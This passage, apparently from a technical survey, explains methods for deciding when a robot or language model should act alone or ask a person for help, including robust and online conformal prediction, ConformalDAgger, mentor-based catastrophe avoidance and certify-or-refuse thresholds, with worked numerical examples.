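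A designer can use incoming data to check whether the proposed weights are plausible. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) describes a test to run on new situations before using the weights to set a threshold. The test checks the mix of situations, so it would not detect a change in what the owner wants.

### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

A designer who can't estimate the weights may still be willing to assume a limit on how far conditions will shift. Robust conformal prediction then finds a cut-off that works for all conditions within that distance of the calibration conditions. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) expresses this cut-off as the ordinary one plus a margin that grows with the distance.

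A shift of size d lowers coverage by at most d, so the simplest version subtracts the largest expected shift from the allowed error rate. To keep errors below 15% under any shift of up to 0.10, the designer calibrates for 5% errors. With the 19 kitchen scores, this raises the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.93. If the designer allows for a shift of 0.15, the calibration target falls to 0% errors and the robot has to ask every time.

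Reweighting gave this same cut-off for the home with 50% clutter, but it did so because the new scenes were harder. The robust version raises the cut-off in every home, including one identical to the place where the designer collected the examples, where the extra questions bring no benefit. The limit is also usually a guess, because the distance between two sets of conditions is hard to measure.

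Rahaman and colleagues reduce the margin by generating calibration data for current conditions. In their example, a vehicle has to avoid pedestrians and other cars. It observes something that affects how they move, such as traffic density, and a generative model produces artificial examples of movement at that density. The margin then has to cover only the difference between the artificial examples and reality. In simulation, this led to fewer safety violations than calibrating once on a fixed data set, though the margin was still necessary when the artificial data were close to the real data. The vehicle responds to uncertainty by keeping its distance rather than asking for help, but a kitchen robot could use the same method if it could observe what was making its instructions harder.

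### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

Online conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. Instead, it assumes that the agent finds out afterwards what the right action was. After each instruction, it updates the cut-off q:

new q = q + γ(miss − ε).

Here ε is the target error rate, γ is a step size that the designer chooses, and "miss" is 1 if the prediction set lacked the right action and 0 otherwise. A miss raises the cut-off, so more options stay in the set and the robot is less likely to act alone. The cut-off falls slightly when the set contains the right action.

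Suppose the target error rate is 15%, the step size is 0.10 and the cut-off starts at 0.70. Each miss raises it by 0.085 and each success lowers it by 0.015. The owner then starts giving less familiar instructions:

| Instruction | Cut-off | Probability an option needs | Probability of the right action | In the set? | Next cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.685 |
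| 2 | 0.685 | 0.315 | 0.18 | No | 0.770 |
| 3 | 0.770 | 0.230 | 0.10 | No | 0.855 |
| 4 | 0.855 | 0.145 | 0.45 | Yes | 0.840 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.160 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.825 |

The original cut-off would have excluded the right action on the fifth instruction, but the two misses had raised the cut-off enough to keep that action in the set.

The rises and falls cancel out when 15% of instructions are misses, so the long-run miss rate settles at that target. With a fixed step size γ and scores between 0 and 1, the miss rate over T instructions is within (1 + γ)/(γT) of the target, whatever the instructions are. For γ = 0.10 this is 11/T, so the miss rate must be within 1.1 percentage points of 15% after 1,000 instructions but can be anywhere from 4% to 26% after 100. After five, the formula guarantees nothing, and the robot in the table missed two.

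The guarantee covers only the average over time. Misses can cluster just after a change, as they did here, or fall on the instructions where a mistake does the most harm. Rahaman and colleagues reject the method for collision avoidance because it doesn't ensure safety at each moment. The rule also becomes more cautious only after a miss, when the robot may already have put the metal bowl in the microwave. A larger step size makes the rule react faster, but a single miss can then cause a long run of extra questions.

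### ConformalDAgger

A robot that acts alone often gets no feedback, which breaks the assumption that it learns the right action every time. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) adapts the update for this case. The cut-off changes only when a person shows the robot the right action, and the size of the change is divided by the probability of getting that feedback. If that probability is one in five, each change is five times as large, so a miss in the example above would raise the cut-off by 0.425 instead of 0.085. The long-run guarantee can then hold only on average over the random timing of feedback, because a robot that by chance gets none never adjusts its cut-off.

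ConformalDAgger is a method for robots that learn by imitating a person. The robot predicts its next movement and puts an interval around it, which should contain the movement the person would have made. Corrections that fall outside the interval make it wider. When the interval's width passes a threshold, the robot asks the person to take over. The robot later retrains on everything the person demonstrated.

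Three earlier methods use triggers that depend on what the robot learned in training:

- EnsembleDAgger asks when several copies of the policy disagree, or when a classifier predicts that the robot's movement would differ from the person's.
- SafeDAgger uses only such a classifier.
- LazyDAgger also uses a classifier, but leaves the person in control until the robot's movements closely match theirs.

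Another approach uses dropout to measure disagreement within a single network. In all of these approaches, the person's corrections improve the policy at the next retraining but don't change the trigger in the meantime. If the person starts doing the task differently, copies trained on the old way may still agree with one another and so not trigger a help request.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in simulation with a robot that had to put a cup where an expert wanted it. They retrained the robot after each of 15 rounds, and the expert changed the goal in the fifth. The expert also gave unrequested feedback on 20% of steps. After the goal changed, the share of steps on which the expert intervened rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The share of the expert's movements that fell outside the predicted interval peaked at 40% for ConformalDAgger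 and 100% for EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger then learned the new goal faster than EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger, and with less intervention than LazyDAgger.

The advantage appeared only when the expert changed. When the expert's goal stayed the same, all four methods did about equally well. When the robot's starting position changed, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed similarly, and only slightly better than the other two.

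In the hardware test, a robot arm wiped a line off a whiteboard. It learned from 50 demonstrations of a straight wipe before the person switched to a zigzag. Over 25 runs, ConformalDAgger asked for much more help than it did with a person who kept wiping straight, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger increased their requests only slightly. LazyDAgger asked about as much as ConformalDAgger overall, but not reliably in every run. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot had the clearest zigzag. Zhao and colleagues judged this by looking at the paths and don't report how often the line came off.

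The method relies heavily on feedback that the robot didn't ask for. The robot doesn't ask for help when its interval is narrow, so it can discover that the person has changed only if the person steps in. In the hardware test, the interface simulated these interventions by prompting the person at random 20% of the time. The method would work much less well for an owner who never corrects the robot unprompted, and owners who do correct it are already giving a good deal of help before the robot asks for any.

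### When one mistake is too many

Online adjustment works by learning from misses, so it suits only mistakes that someone can correct. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* studies irreparable mistakes. At each step, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. A 99.9% chance at each of 1,000 steps gives only a 37% chance overall. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

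The central assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules for the mentor's behaviour and favours those that match the mentor's answers so far. It occasionally asks the mentor for help at random to improve its estimate of which rule the mentor follows. At all other steps, it picks the action that a favoured rule suggests and finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. The agent acts if that situation is similar enough and asks for help otherwise. The candidate rules keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check limits the harm that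 each mistake can do.

The agent asks for help on a smaller share of steps as the number of steps, T, grows. If n numbers describe each situation, the theorem's upper limit on that share is roughly proportional to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving the limit therefore takes 64 times as many steps when n is 1 and about 4 trillion times as many when n is 10. An agent may do better in practice than this worst-case limit, but describing a camera image takes far more than ten numbers.

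The theorem also requires the mentor's rule to come from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. Without this, local generalization is not enough. Suppose the situations lie along a line divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000 each time. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. It will guess wrong in about half of them, and the small risks add up to near-certain catastrophe, though a mentor who knows the coin tosses would be perfectly safe.

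Local generalization is necessary too. If any departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which the paper proves is impossible with few questions, even when the mentor's rule is simple. Whether local generalization holds in practice depends on how the agent measures similarity. A robot that compares bowls by appearance would treat a white-enameled metal bowl as very similar to a plastic one, but the mentor's answer for the plastic bowl is dangerous for the metal one.

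An agent could avoid catastrophe and still do its job badly. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the total rewards of an agent and a mentor who start from the same position and then act separately. If the robot breaks the microwave on the first day, it loses the reward from every later meal that the mentor would have heated. The researchers prove that, under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks for help still falls towards zero. The new upper limit on that share shrinks faster, but halving it still takes 16 times as many steps when one number describes the situation and about 4 million times as many when ten numbers do.

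Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It starts with no knowledge, so it has to ask for help in every kind of situation, though they expect a set of past examples would help a great deal. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and the anomaly detectors in the CoinRun experiment fell far short of that.

### Declining to certify a threshold

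Sometimes no threshold meets the owner's requirements, or there is too little data to find one that does. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can report this before anyone uses a threshold. The owner sets two requirements. For example, a question-answering system must answer at least 60% of questions itself, and at most 10% of those answers may be wrong. Without the first requirement, a system could meet the second by handing nearly every question to a person.

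The method tests a fixed list of thresholds. Labelled examples from the old conditions, reweighted to match the new ones, give a cautious estimate of the error rate. Unlabelled questions from the new conditions give a cautious estimate of the share that the system would answer. The method approves a threshold only if both estimates meet the requirements. Otherwise it refuses and reports which requirement was not met. Approval takes more labelled examples when the requirements are close to the best the system can do. In one family of simulations, halving that gap took about four times as many.

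Liu and colleagues compare three levels of knowledge about the shift. Given the exact weights, the method approved a threshold in 583 of 1,024 simulated cases. When it had to estimate the weights, assuming equal weights within each of several groups, it approved a threshold in only 8 of them. Neither version approved a threshold that broke the requirements. They also prove that when only an upper limit on the weights is known, there are some requirements for which no reliable method is guaranteed to approve a workable threshold, however much data it has.

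Weighted conformal prediction, run on the same cases, gave a threshold in 40 of them and broke the requirements in all 40. Its guarantee covers the average over all questions, not the error rate among the answers the system chooses to give. A robust method approved nothing, so a person would have had to answer every question. Using the estimated weights with no allowance for error produced a threshold in all 1,024 cases, and 662 of these broke the requirements significantly often.

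The only test with real language models used Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Liu and colleagues calibrated each on reading questions from SQuAD and applied it to questions from NewsQA, with the 60% and 10% requirements. The method did not approve a threshold in any of the 1,000 runs with each model. A later check against the correct answers suggested that this was right. If at most 10% of the answers could be wrong, Llama could answer about 5% of the questions itself and DeepSeek about 21%. But the method had approved only eight of 1,024 simulated cases, so it might also have approved none here even if a good threshold had existed.

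Skipping the allowance for error was much worse for Llama. That simpler method approved a threshold in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of the answers were wrong. For DeepSeek, it approved a threshold in only one run, with 22% of answers wrong. More data would not have made either system acceptable. The owner would have needed a better model or had to let a person answer far more of the questions.
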